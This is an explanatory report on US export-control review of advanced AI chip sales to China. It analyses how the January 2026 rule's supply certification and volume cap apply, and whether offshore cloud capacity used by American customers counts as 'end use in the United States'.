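# Judging whether exported AI chips serve US users: location, workloads and offshore cloud capacity

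## Why export reviewers ask where AI chips run and who uses them

The United States restricts exports of the most powerful computer chips used for artificial intelligence (AI). A company needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, to ship these chips to China or a number of other countries. In October 2022, BIS added controls on advanced computing chips to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which it administers. It followed these a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and has revised the controls several times since.

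At first, reviewers mostly studied the foreign buyer. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also made them consider supply to the United States. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), hereafter the "January 2026 rule", opened a path for sales of the Nvidia H200 and similar chips to China. One condition is that the sales must not delay or displace supply "for end use in the United States". Reviewers therefore need a way to tell which chips serve American users. A shipping address is not enough, because American companies run and rent chips in data centres abroad, and foreign companies rent chips located in the United States.

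### Chips, data centres and rented computing

An AI chip is a processor that performs very large numbers of simple arithmetic operations in parallel. Training an AI model and running it to answer requests (inference) both consist mostly of such arithmetic.

BIS ranks chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP). In simplified form, TPP is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations, or the number of binary digits in each value. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 16,000, as does one that performs 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The January 2026 rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, including the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Officials can also add up TPP across thousands of chips, and BIS now sets some of its limits as such totals.

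A data centre is a building that supplies many servers with power, cooling and network connections. Inside it, operators wire AI chips together into clusters that work on one task as a single machine. A cluster's owner may use it or rent it out over a network, a business called Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS). *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo by Tang and Tran (2026) for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, describes how firms build leading AI systems on rented clusters "without ever importing the chips themselves". In their view, this strains an export control system designed around goods that cross borders, and "blurs the line between ownership and use".

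IaaS providers record how much computing each customer uses so they can bill for it, and Tang and Tran point out that this can make cloud access look more traceable than a physical export. But the account holder named in a billing record may not be the one doing the computing. Tang and Tran also cite reports of Chinese-linked customers who hid behind intermediaries.

### The licence and its reviewers

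Under *Part 750* of the Export Administration Regulations, an export licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) authorises one transaction, limited to the items, end uses and parties that the applicant described. BIS can revoke the licence without notice. A licence obtained through a false or misleading statement is void from the day of issue, so a wrong account of who will use the chips can invalidate it.

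BIS does not decide alone. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50*, which holds the export control statute, the Secretary of Commerce acts in consultation with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, and all three may review any application. Energy's main interest is nuclear proliferation. AI chips fall partly under controls that BIS maintains for "regional stability", a ground that concerns Defense and State in particular. When the agencies disagree, the application climbs a ladder of committees:

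| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| First check and referral | BIS | 9 days from registration |
| Recommendation to approve or deny | Defense, Energy and State | 30 days from referral |
| Decision if the agencies disagree | Chair of the Operating Committee | 14 days |
| Appeal and majority vote | Advisory Committee on Export Policy | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide |
| Further appeal and majority vote | Export Administration Review Board | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide |
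| Last appeal | The President | 5 days to appeal |

If each of these steps takes the maximum time allowed, the total is 90 days, the period within which BIS must resolve an application or refer it to the President. An agency that does not respond within its 30 days counts as having no objection. In practice, a case can take much longer because the clock stops for several reasons, including requests to the applicant for more information.

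The time limit for reviewing an application can also pause for a pre-licence check, in which US officials establish who the recipient is and whether the statements in the application are accurate. If the recipient or its government prevents the check, reviewers take that into account. Before approval, the check is the reviewers' most direct way to answer questions such as who will actually use a cluster.

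Under a presumption of denial, reviewers expect to refuse an application unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to approve it. Under case-by-case review, they weigh the particular facts without that expectation, though they can still refuse. The review standard also affects how many applications are filed. When BIS moved H200-class exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, it expected about 100 more applications a year.

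The change applies only to exports from the United States to end users located in China or Macau. A Chinese company that wants the same chips for a subsidiary in Thailand still faces a presumption of denial. Reviewers therefore need to know both where the chips will be located and where the company is headquartered to decide which standard applies.

### Exporter, ultimate consignee, end user

The Bureau of Industry and Security defines each party's role in the EAR. The exporter is the person in the United States with the authority to determine and control sending items out of the country. The ultimate consignee is the principal party abroad who receives them, which excludes freight forwarders and other intermediaries. The end user is the "person abroad that receives and ultimately uses the exported or reexported items". A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. A separate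 section on the parties to a licence adds the purchaser, the person abroad who contracts to buy the items.

The purchaser, ultimate consignee and end user of an export can be one company or several. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Who Is the Ultimate Consignee?* (2023) answers exporters' questions about shipments in which the end user and the ultimate consignee are separate entities in different countries.

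"End use" is a looser term, with no entry in the definitions as they stood in August 2026. The nearest thing to a definition is an instruction for the application form in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 748* of the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The applicant must name the ultimate consignee, name the end user if that is someone else, and give "a complete and detailed description" of the intended end use. BIS does not accept "research", "manufacturing" or "scientific uses", so it would presumably reject "AI computing" too.

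BIS defines the single word "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. The definition was written for controls on technical know-how and fits rented chips poorly. Under it, the company that operates and maintains the data centre would be the clearest user, while the customer whose programs run on the chips would be a doubtful case.

The EAR defines an end user as a person abroad, yet in the January 2026 rule BIS wrote of "end users in the United States", a phrase that can't apply to anyone under that definition. Reviewers therefore have to use the phrase's ordinary meaning, which leaves unclear whether the rule protects an American company that uses chips in another country.

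Related definitions help little. "United States" covers the states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico, other possessions, foreign trade zones and the outer continental shelf. This sets the country's boundaries but doesn't settle what it means to use a distant machine from inside them. "U.S. person" includes companies organised under American law and their foreign branches, but BIS applies that definition only to listed sections, and the sections on reviewing chip applications are not among them.

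The regulation is worded more narrowly than the press release for the January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), which refers to production capacity available to "U.S. customers". That phrase would cover an American company with a data centre overseas, but a press release does not amend a regulation. The November 2026 rule, introduced below, also amends the part of the EAR that contains the definitions, so a reviewer should work from the current text.

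### Four facts about one cluster

Suppose a start-up in California rents a cluster in Norway from a British operator, and uses it to analyse scans for hospitals in Germany. Four facts about this cluster matter to a reviewer, and each leads to a different country:

- The chips sit in Norway.
- A British company owns them.
- A Californian company rents them.
- The renter serves customers in Germany.

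The EAR's roles cover only part of this arrangement. If an American manufacturer ships the chips, it is the exporter. The British operator is the ultimate consignee and probably also the end user, since it receives and runs the chips. All the computing is done for the start-up's benefit, but the start-up does not meet the definition of end user, both because it never takes possession of the chips and because it is not abroad. It is a remote user, a person or company that uses chips over a network without possessing them. The standard application form has no block for remote users, so the start-up's name would appear only if the exporter put it in the description of the end use or under "additional information".

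The four facts also differ in how long they last. The chips may stay in Norway for years, while the start-up could give up its contract next month and a company from Singapore could take its place. If reviewers approve an export because of who will rent the chips, the operator can later change renters without moving any servers.

### Three tests, and where reviewers need them

Reviewers could define "American use" of a chip in at least three ways. Under a location test, the chip must be in the United States. Under a user test, the people or companies using the chip must be in the United States, wherever the chip is. Under a headquarters test, the company that receives or operates the chip, or that company's ultimate parent, must have its headquarters in the United States.

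The Norwegian cluster fails the location test, and it fails the headquarters test because its operator is British. It passes the user test if the start-up counts as the user but fails if the German hospitals do, so anyone who adopts that test also has to decide how far down the chain of customers to look. If the operator were a Seattle company instead, the cluster would pass the headquarters test even if the company rented every chip to a customer in Singapore.

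The choice between these tests matters in two kinds of case, the first being shipments to a third country. For these shipments, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already looks at where a company is headquartered, mainly to find Chinese companies. Since November 2023 it has required licences for advanced chips going to companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under US arms embargo, which includes China. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep seeking those licences. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the requirement also covers these companies' subsidiaries wherever they operate.

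In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the "November 2026 rule", the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts chips destined for US-headquartered companies if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the exemption extends to recipients whose ultimate parent is American. The rule also restricts remote access by Chinese companies. In a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS said its purpose was to stop buyers from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

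If the example cluster were in Malaysia instead of Norway, the British operator would need a licence, and might well argue in its application that the chips will serve a Californian customer. Reviewers would then have to decide whether they believe that claim and how much weight to give it.

The other kind of case is a sale to China. American users are not parties to the sale, but the applicant promises not to reduce their supply. The January 2026 rule requires the applicant to certify that promise with data (the supply certification). It also limits exports of a chip to China and Macau to 50 percent of the processing performance shipped for end use in the United States (the volume cap). If the Norwegian cluster counts as American use, its chips add to the total BIS uses to calculate the cap, so the applicant may sell more to China.

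## What an applicant to sell chips to China must show about American supply

The conditions for selling H200-class chips to China are in paragraph (dd) of supplement no. 2 to part 748 of the EAR, which sets extra requirements for particular kinds of application. Of the nine items in paragraph (dd)(1), items (i) to (iii) concern American supply: a count of units shipped, the supply certification and the volume cap. The other six mostly concern the Chinese recipient and the chips themselves.

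The applicant supplies the figures and files them through SNAP-R, the online application system of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In the January 2026 rule, BIS committed to "routinely confirm" relevant parts of what applicants certify, using whatever methods it thinks appropriate. BIS issued the rule as final without inviting public comment, so there are no published replies to comments that might explain its terms.

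### The count of chips shipped to American customers

Under item (i), the applicant reports how many units of each chip in the application have gone to commercial customers in the United States for end use there. The count runs up to the time of the application, but BIS gives no starting date. The natural choice is the chip's launch, which is also the starting point for the volume cap.

BIS also does not define "commercial". A cloud company is clearly a commercial customer, but a national laboratory or a public university may not be, and on a strict reading its chips would not be counted.

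Item (i) does not limit the count to the applicant's own sales. Nvidia can add up its own H200 shipments, but the exporter can also be a distributor or server maker, which would have to get the total from Nvidia. Even Nvidia may be unable to track chips that server makers buy and resell.

The applicant must also report five specifications: TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth (how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips), the amount of memory packaged with the chip, and peak power consumption. It must explain any change in them since launch. BIS uses the same five figures in the volume cap to identify the chip whose American shipments count. A version of the H200 with more memory might therefore need its own American sales record. BIS does not explain how large a change makes a chip a different product.

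### No delay to American orders

The supply certification in item (ii) has two parts. In one, the applicant certifies that there are sufficient supplies of the product in the United States, and that it will not fill the Chinese order if doing so would delay "any existing or new orders" from American customers.

This half protects American orders for any of the applicant's "advanced-node integrated circuits", the EAR's term for chips made with advanced manufacturing processes, not just orders for the H200. If H200 exports to China delayed an American order for Nvidia's newest chip, the delay would count even if H200s were plentiful in the United States. Like the unit count, the wording best suits an applicant that designs chips. If a distributor applies, it's unclear which products are "its" products.

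Because the promise covers new orders, it can't be fully judged on the day of the application. In the preamble, BIS describes a forecast that the export "would not result in any delay", but the regulation contains a continuing commitment to hold back exports if they would cause one. An applicant could make an honest forecast in March and still have to stop shipping in September because a large American order had arrived.

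BIS asks for "necessary supporting data" but does not specify which data. A reviewer would presumably want the order book, current stock, production schedules, and promised and actual delivery dates for American customers.

The hardest phrase to apply is "taking into account normal lead times", where a lead time is the interval between order and delivery. Suppose a supplier used to deliver in 20 weeks, but demand has outgrown production and every buyer now waits 40. An American customer's 40-week order is on time if the current wait counts as normal, but 20 weeks late if normal means the wait before the shortage. The regulation doesn't set a reference period, so an applicant can choose the baseline that suits it unless reviewers insist on another. The choice matters most when chips are scarce, which is also when American buyers most need the protection.

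Reviewers must also establish whether the exports themselves would delay American orders, because the commitment applies only if they would. Orders can run late for other reasons, such as a memory shortage or an unfinished data centre.

### No diversion of foundry capacity

In the other half of the supply certification, the applicant must certify that production for China will not use global foundry capacity that would otherwise make "similar node or more advanced" chips for end users in the United States. A foundry makes chips to other companies' designs, and a node is a generation of manufacturing process. TSMC, for example, makes the H200 for Nvidia in Taiwan, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

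The reviewer has to judge what a factory would have made without the Chinese order, which can't be counted from shipments. The protected chips need not be the applicant's own, so capacity that a competitor would have used to serve American users appears to count too. Nvidia can document its bookings at TSMC, but it can't easily show what TSMC would otherwise have done with the capacity. TSMC is better placed to know, but BIS does not require a statement from it.

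Several terms lack definitions:

- **"Similar node."** BIS does not specify how close two manufacturing processes must be.
- **"Diverted."** A foundry might move a production slot from an American order to a Chinese one, or add new capacity and give it to the Chinese order first. The first is plainly diversion, while the second is open to argument.
- **"Foundry capacity."** An H200 also needs high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, either of which can be the bottleneck. The usual sense of "foundry" covers the processor but not necessarily the other two.

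BIS also sets no period for this comparison. The certification covers only future diversion (capacity "will not be diverted"), so it is a weak test for chips that already exist. An applicant with finished H200s in a warehouse can truthfully certify that selling them will divert no capacity, even if manufacturing them diverted some.

### The volume cap

Item (iii) contains the only numerical limit on supply. The applicant must provide evidence that, for the chip in question:

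*total TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × total TPP shipped to customers in the United States for end use there*

BIS states the cap in TPP, but for a single chip model it is effectively a limit on units. Every H200 has the same TPP, so the cap allows one for China or Macau for every two shipped for American end use. TPP would matter only if BIS pooled chips with different TPPs, and the phrase "the same advanced computing commodities" suggests that it does not.

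The American total includes shipments of the chip in the United States from the first commercial shipments there to the time of the application. BIS does not tell applicants to subtract chips that have since gone out of service or moved abroad. American sales made after the application don't raise its limit, though they could support a later application.

BIS specifies no dates for the Chinese side of the calculation. The word "aggregate" suggests that the applicant should add past exports to the proposed ones, since otherwise each new application could claim the full 50 percent again. It is less clear whether the applicant must also include other companies' exports of the same chip, or chips that BIS has licensed but nobody has shipped. Including the unshipped chips could make a large difference, because most approvals on record had not led to deliveries when BIS compiled the data.

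The cap also prevents a seller from launching a new model in China first, because a chip with no American shipments has a cap of zero. BIS's summary of the rule limits the new policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule, but paragraph (dd) contains no such condition.

### The wordings side by side

BIS describes the American side of these tests in several different ways:

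| Where | What the words govern | Exact words |
|---|---|---|
| Item (i) | Unit count | "commercial customers in the United States for end use in the United States" |
| Item (ii) | Delay to orders | "customers in the United States for end use in the United States" |
| Item (ii) | Foundry capacity | "end users in the United States" |
| Item (iii) | Volume cap | "customers in the United States for end-use in the United States" |
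| Preamble | Unit count | "shipped in the United States" |
| Preamble | Volume cap | "customers for end use in the United States" |
| Preamble | Purpose of the conditions | "supply capacity of the United States" |
| Press release | Production capacity | "U.S. customers" |

The unit count, the delay test and the volume cap each require both the customer and the end use to be in the United States. The foundry test specifies only the end user's location. When BIS describes the cap in the preamble, it mentions only the place of use. The press release mentions neither the customer's location nor the place of use.

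The press release also uses a different baseline from the regulation. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) quotes the release's requirement that exports not reduce production capacity "currently available to U.S. customers". The regulation's baseline is capacity that would otherwise have served American users, which could include a production line that opens next year.

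Loose paraphrases can also change the arithmetic. The January 2026 rule opens the case-by-case path only to exports from the United States, and a laboratory must test the chips there first. The law firm summary *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, from ArentFox Schiff, explains that chips made abroad must therefore enter the United States and incur a 25 percent duty before going on to China. Every Taiwanese-made H200 sold this way is shipped to the United States first, but the words "for end use in the United States" exclude it from the American total. The summary paraphrases the unit count as chips "shipped to the United States", and the rule's preamble uses "shipped in the United States". Taken literally, either phrase would count chips bound for China toward the American total and so raise the cap on sales to China.

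These differences in wording may be accidental, because the drafting is uneven. The volume cap refers to "advanced-node integrate circuits", and "end use" is hyphenated in some items but not in others. Lawyers usually presume that an agency that changes its words within one paragraph intends a different meaning, which would make the foundry test broader or narrower than the tests beside it. The regulation still takes priority over the preamble and the press release where they conflict, but its text alone does not make clear what "end use in the United States" means for a chip that an American customer uses remotely.

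### If the certification is missing

A complete paragraph (dd) certification secures only case-by-case review, and an application without one falls back to a presumption of denial.

BIS also allows case-by-case review if the applicant commits to submit the certification before export. Reviewers may therefore have to decide on a licence before seeing the supply data, in which case the certification becomes a condition on shipping the chips.

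A bare commitment fits poorly with the rest of the paragraph. BIS asks for the unit count "at the time of the license application", and the American total in the volume cap runs only to that date. A reviewer who receives only a commitment should ask for at least those figures before making a recommendation.

### The remaining conditions

Items (iv) to (ix) cover the recipient, the remote users and the hardware:

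- **Prohibited uses and parties.** The applicant confirms that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons uses, and that specified restricted parties will not receive them or get remote access.
- **Customer screening.** The applicant obtains the ultimate consignee's procedures for checking customers and gives BIS a description of them.
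- **Remote users.** The applicant lists any intended IaaS customers who are located in, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela.
- **Rented computing.** If the recipient rents out the chips, the applicant verifies limits on transferring model weights (the numerical values that a model learns in training) and on giving prohibited parties access to algorithms trained on the chips.
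- **Physical security.** The applicant describes the ultimate consignee's physical security.
- **Laboratory testing.** An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States checks every shipment before export. It may test a sample that it chooses from each batch.

The laboratory confirms technical specifications such as TPP and memory bandwidth. It does not check order books, foundry bookings or American shipment totals, so no independent party verifies the supply figures. The list of remote users covers only people who will use the exported chips, and BIS requires no matching list for the chips that the applicant counts as American.

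### Amendments and guidance since January 2026

BIS had not changed the paragraph by late August 2026. A copy on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes US trade regulations, still had the January wording when checked on 26 August, including the misprint "integrate circuits".

The November 2026 rule amends part 748, which contains paragraph (dd). The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary lists the controls on remote access and on the five countries, tighter presumptions for chip manufacturing, and the formal repeal of an earlier worldwide licensing scheme. It lists no change to the H200 supply tests, but a summary can omit small amendments, so a reviewer should check the current text of part 748 before relying on the January wording.

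BIS has issued other guidance on advanced chips in 2026, but none of it is known to address what applicants must show about American supply. The May guidance concerned Chinese-headquartered companies outside China. A follow-up, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), confirmed that the same license requirement covers products containing the chips. The index in BIS's *Guidance & Frequently Asked Questions* has a general 2026 entry on advanced computing but none specifically for the H200 rule. On 5 December 2026, BIS's home page featured the November rule and its FAQs but had no announcement about paragraph (dd).

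The Commerce Department told Reuters that it still treats the January rule as the basis for H200 licensing. The story, AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), was published on 20 November, the day after the November rule took effect.

### Licences granted and chips shipped

The fullest record of licences is the data the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November 2026. AsiaOne reported that BIS approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies from December 2025 through May 2026, about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship. The period starts before the January rule took effect, so the total may include approvals that predate the supply tests. If the volume cap applied to all 879,000 chips, it would require shipments of about 1.76 million chips for American end use.

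The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31 percent of the total. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped", although Chris McGuire, a former US official, described the four companies' share as chips "sent to China".

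Deliveries came later and were much smaller. In May, Reuters reported that about ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy H200s but none had received any. On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House committee that there had been "very few shipments" and called the quantity "trivial", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals, which makes it unclear how closely anyone examined the supply data.

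Beijing has restricted these sales more tightly than Washington has. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that chips had begun to arrive, but that most of the chips the US allowed each buyer had to stay outside the mainland. James put that allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, which is less than the committee's figure for Tencent. By November, several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s.

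AsiaOne reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200 product family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors, without giving a reason, that the company had stopped shipping these chips and had no current plans to resume.

Reuters also reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to allow them into the mainland. Most of these cannot be part of the quarter's sales, because $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be only $4,000 each, far below the price of an H200. Morrison Foerster points out that US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China. If the chips went there under these licences, they would probably count towards the volume cap as exports to China, even though no mainland company has been able to use them.

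## Whether offshore capacity used by American customers counts as American end use

The January 2026 rule does not define "end use in the United States", and there is no known FAQ, guidance document or official statement on whether a chip in Ireland or Norway can qualify if it serves American customers. The closest thing to an answer is the phrase "U.S. customers" in the January press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS could settle the question with a single FAQ. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS is accepting comments on the November 2026 rule until 19 January 2027. An exporter might raise the question there, although BIS invited comments only on that rule's own changes.

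The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, gives the most direct published reading in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). IFP reads the supply certification as leaving out chips that American companies buy to install abroad, but says chips abroad "may still qualify if they support US end-users via remote access". It doesn't argue for this from the wording. Its estimate of the volume cap also uses a different test, counting only the H200s deployed in the United States, which it assumes to be about 75 percent of the total.

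Another think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), also counts by location. Its *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), by Janet Egan and James Sanders, estimates how many chips are "sold for end use in America" from America's share of the computing power installed outside China, which is about 85 percent. But it also describes the 85 percent as chips "sold to U.S. customers", so Egan and Sanders may not have meant to choose between counting by location and counting by customer. Both think tanks may have counted by location because there is public data on where large clusters are, while cloud companies keep their customer records private.

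Law firms' summaries don't help much. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) shortens the foundry condition to chips "for US end users". Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) shortens the promise about delays to "US end-user orders". Neither firm discusses American customers' chips abroad.

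A reviewer must therefore work from the wording and purpose of the rule. The supply certification contains two separate promises, called here the delay clause (no delay to American orders) and the foundry clause (no diversion of manufacturing capacity). The answer matters for both clauses, the unit count and the volume cap, and it may differ among them.

### The case for the location test

In the unit count, the delay clause and the volume cap, BIS named the United States twice, once for the customer and once for the end use. The end-use wording should add something to "customers in the United States", or BIS could have left it out. Under the location test, that wording excludes an American company that buys chips for a data centre abroad.

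The second mention also has an effect under the user test, because it would exclude an American company that buys chips to serve foreigners. The repetition therefore counts against any reading on which an American buyer is enough, but it doesn't settle whether American end use depends on where the chips are or who uses them.

For the unit count and the volume cap, BIS counts chips "shipped to" customers in the United States. A chip sent from Taiwan to Dublin has not been shipped to a customer in the United States in the ordinary sense of those words, even if the customer is billed in Seattle.

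The EAR also tend to place use where the hardware is. Nearly everything in BIS's definition of "use", such as installation and maintenance, happens there. Morgan Lewis notes that BIS has long held that remote access to cloud services is not by itself an export, although the November 2026 rule now restricts some such access. If renting a chip in Ireland to a customer in California exports nothing to California, it is odd to say that the chip's end use has moved there.

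The other side of the volume cap provides another argument for the location test. BIS counts chips "exported to China or Macau", so chips that a Chinese company rents in another country do not use up any of the cap. The location test would count chips by place on both sides, while the user test would compare the chips that Americans use worldwide with the chips that are physically in China.

There is also some evidence of purpose, though it offers only modest support. President Trump imposed the 25 percent tariff on H200-class chips the day before the rule took effect, and Mayer Brown lists chips imported for "use in US data centers" among the exemptions. *A Mixed Bag of Chips* (2026), an article on JD Supra, a site where law firms publish, says the January measures were intended to let the government "prioritize supply for U.S. datacenters". However, the tariff is a separate legal instrument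 with its own definitions, and the article is a lawyer's account of what officials wanted.

Location is also the easiest fact to check. Shipping papers show a delivery address, and an inspector can visit a building. If the test depended on private customer records instead, BIS would struggle to confirm an applicant's figures.

The location test has at least one awkward result. If a Singaporean company rents a cluster in Virginia for its own use, every chip in the cluster counts as American use and helps the applicant sell more chips to China, even though no American uses its computing power.

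### The case for the user test

The argument for the user test starts from the purpose of the conditions. In the preamble to the January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security explains that the conditions should ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities do not exceed "the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". "Supply capacity" could well mean chips inside the country, but "capabilities" is broader, because a country's AI companies can train models on any cluster they can access, wherever it is.

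Suppose a San Francisco laboratory has arranged to rent a new cluster in Norway, and the supplier sends the chips to Shanghai instead. The laboratory would train its next model later than planned, just as it would if the lost cluster had been in Ohio. It may not have chosen Norway itself. According to IFP, laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from cloud companies, which buy the chips and deploy them in their own data centres. Those cloud companies already report that they can't meet demand.

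How much this matters depends on how much American computing moves abroad. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) on the worldwide licensing scheme that BIS has since repealed, argues that demand is growing so fast that it is neither "practical nor expedient to limit AI infrastructure to U.S. soil", and that American and allied firms must expand overseas. If that is right, the location test would leave a growing amount of American computing unprotected. But IFP puts about three quarters of the world's AI computing power in the United States and expects the pattern to continue. CSIS also warns that every new site abroad gives chips another route to leak, a reason for caution about offshore capacity in general.

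The best textual support for the user test is in a part of the rule unrelated to American supply. Applicants must provide a list of cloud customers, whom the Bureau of Industry and Security calls "remote end users" and classifies by their own location rather than that of the chips. A company in Russia that rents an H200 in Shanghai is, for this purpose, a remote end user located in Russia. By the same logic, a company in California that rents a chip in Ireland is an end user located in the United States.

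In the customer-screening condition, BIS calls people with remote access simply "end users" rather than "remote end users". So in paragraph (dd), at least, a person can be an end user without taking possession of a chip, despite the EAR's general definition.

However, this shows where the *user* is, while three of the four supply conditions depend on where the *use* is. When a Californian uses a machine in Ireland, ordinary English allows us to say that the use happens in either place.

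A broad reading complicates the purpose argument because it has opposite effects in different conditions. In the delay and foundry clauses, counting offshore capacity protects more American customers and makes exports to China harder to justify. In the volume cap, counting it raises the American total and allows more exports to China. Anyone who favours the user test because it protects American access should therefore want it in the supply certification but not in the cap. An applicant has the opposite interest, since it would like to count chips delivered to Ireland towards the cap but ignore late deliveries there. Reviewers should ask each applicant to state which reading it has used and not accept two readings of the same words.

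### The case for the headquarters test

Politicians and officials often describe the supply conditions as protection for American companies. On 14 January 2026, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to praise the new certification (House Select Committee on China, 2026). He quoted both clauses and restated them as benefiting "American customers" and "domestic customers". He ended by asking what the department was doing to ensure "American companies are always at the head of the line". The press release's phrase "U.S. customers" fits this view, since a Seattle company that builds capacity in Ireland is still an American customer.

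BIS has since given American companies abroad this kind of preference through the headquarters exemption in the November 2026 rule. A company's headquarters is also easy to look up and rarely moves.

The supply conditions in the January rule refer only to place, which is a serious obstacle to counting offshore capacity used by American customers as American end use. Elsewhere in the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security repeatedly used "headquartered in", both for Chinese-owned companies in other countries and for remote users with parents in listed countries. It also used the phrase for American companies, requiring the laboratory that tests the chips to be headquartered in the United States and, separately, to do the testing there. The drafters clearly knew the difference between where a company is based and where something happens.

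Moolenaar's letter is weak evidence against that, because he neither wrote nor administers the rule, his main subject was a shortage of memory chips, and his phrase "domestic customers" fits the location test just as well. The November exemption determines who may receive chips without a licence, not whose supply an export to China might reduce. IFP rejects the headquarters test outright, noting that the rule does not cover "all purchases by US-headquartered companies writ large".

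The test also gives the wrong answer inside the United States. If a Japanese company runs a data centre in Texas for Texan hospitals, its chips fail the headquarters test. But the use is certainly in the United States and the customer may well be too, so the chips fit the regulation's wording about as well as any could. A headquarters test could therefore at most supplement a test of place.

### How each test fits the four conditions

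The location test fits the unit count and the volume cap best. An applicant who wants to count offshore chips under the user test has to read "shipped to" as "sold to" and treat the end use as happening where the user is. Under the headquarters test, the words "for end use in the United States" would have no effect.

The wording of the volume cap also counts against the headquarters test. BIS starts the American total from the first shipments to "commercial U.S. customers in the United States". If "U.S. customers" meant customers located in the country, "in the United States" would be redundant. "U.S." probably refers to nationality, and if so, BIS still thought it necessary to add a requirement about location. This one phrase is weak evidence because the paragraph is unevenly drafted, but the phrase doesn't support the idea that American nationality is enough.

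The delay clause is a closer case. BIS refers to "orders from customers in the United States" and does not mention shipment, so an order from a Seattle company for its Irish site satisfies the first half of the phrase. Whether the order counts then depends on the second half, "for end use in the United States".

BIS uses the same words in the volume cap and the delay clause, so if the Irish site is outside the cap, it should be outside the delay clause too. BIS also begins the delay clause by asking for sufficient supplies of the product "in the United States", which refers to stock inside the country.

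IFP would allow some offshore chips to qualify under this clause, and BIS could reasonably adopt that reading because the clause is meant to protect American buyers. BIS would then need to explain why the same phrase has a narrower meaning a few lines later. The current wording better supports the location test.

In the foundry clause, BIS wrote only "end users in the United States". To apply the location test, a reviewer has to add a requirement that BIS included in the other three conditions but left out of this one. The user test works with the clause as written, because elsewhere in the same paragraph BIS treats people with remote access as end users located in their own countries.

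The preamble gives this reading some support. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains its concern about foundry capacity by referring to effects on the production of similar or more advanced chips "in a way that would be detrimental to U.S. national security interests", without saying that those chips must be going to the United States.

A further, practical reason is that the foundry clause concerns chips that nobody has made yet, which may have no delivery address. IFP explains that large customers reserve manufacturing capacity long in advance but often decide much later which products to make with it. A foundry can probably name the customer who would have used a production slot, but it is less likely to know which building the chips would have gone to.

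The foundry clause leaves more room for offshore capacity than the other three conditions, and the user test is the more natural reading of it, though there are respectable arguments against that reading. In the same rule, BIS describes the Chinese recipients as "end-users located in China or Macau", plainly meaning companies that receive chips there. "End users in the United States" could likewise mean companies that receive chips in America. The EAR's general definition also requires an end user to receive the item. And the missing words may just be an oversight. IFP, for one, gives the delay and foundry clauses the same scope.

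This reading need not remove protection from chips inside the United States. A company that runs a data centre in Virginia is an end user in the United States in the everyday sense, no matter who rents its servers. Under the broader reading, American customers who rent servers located abroad also count as American end users.

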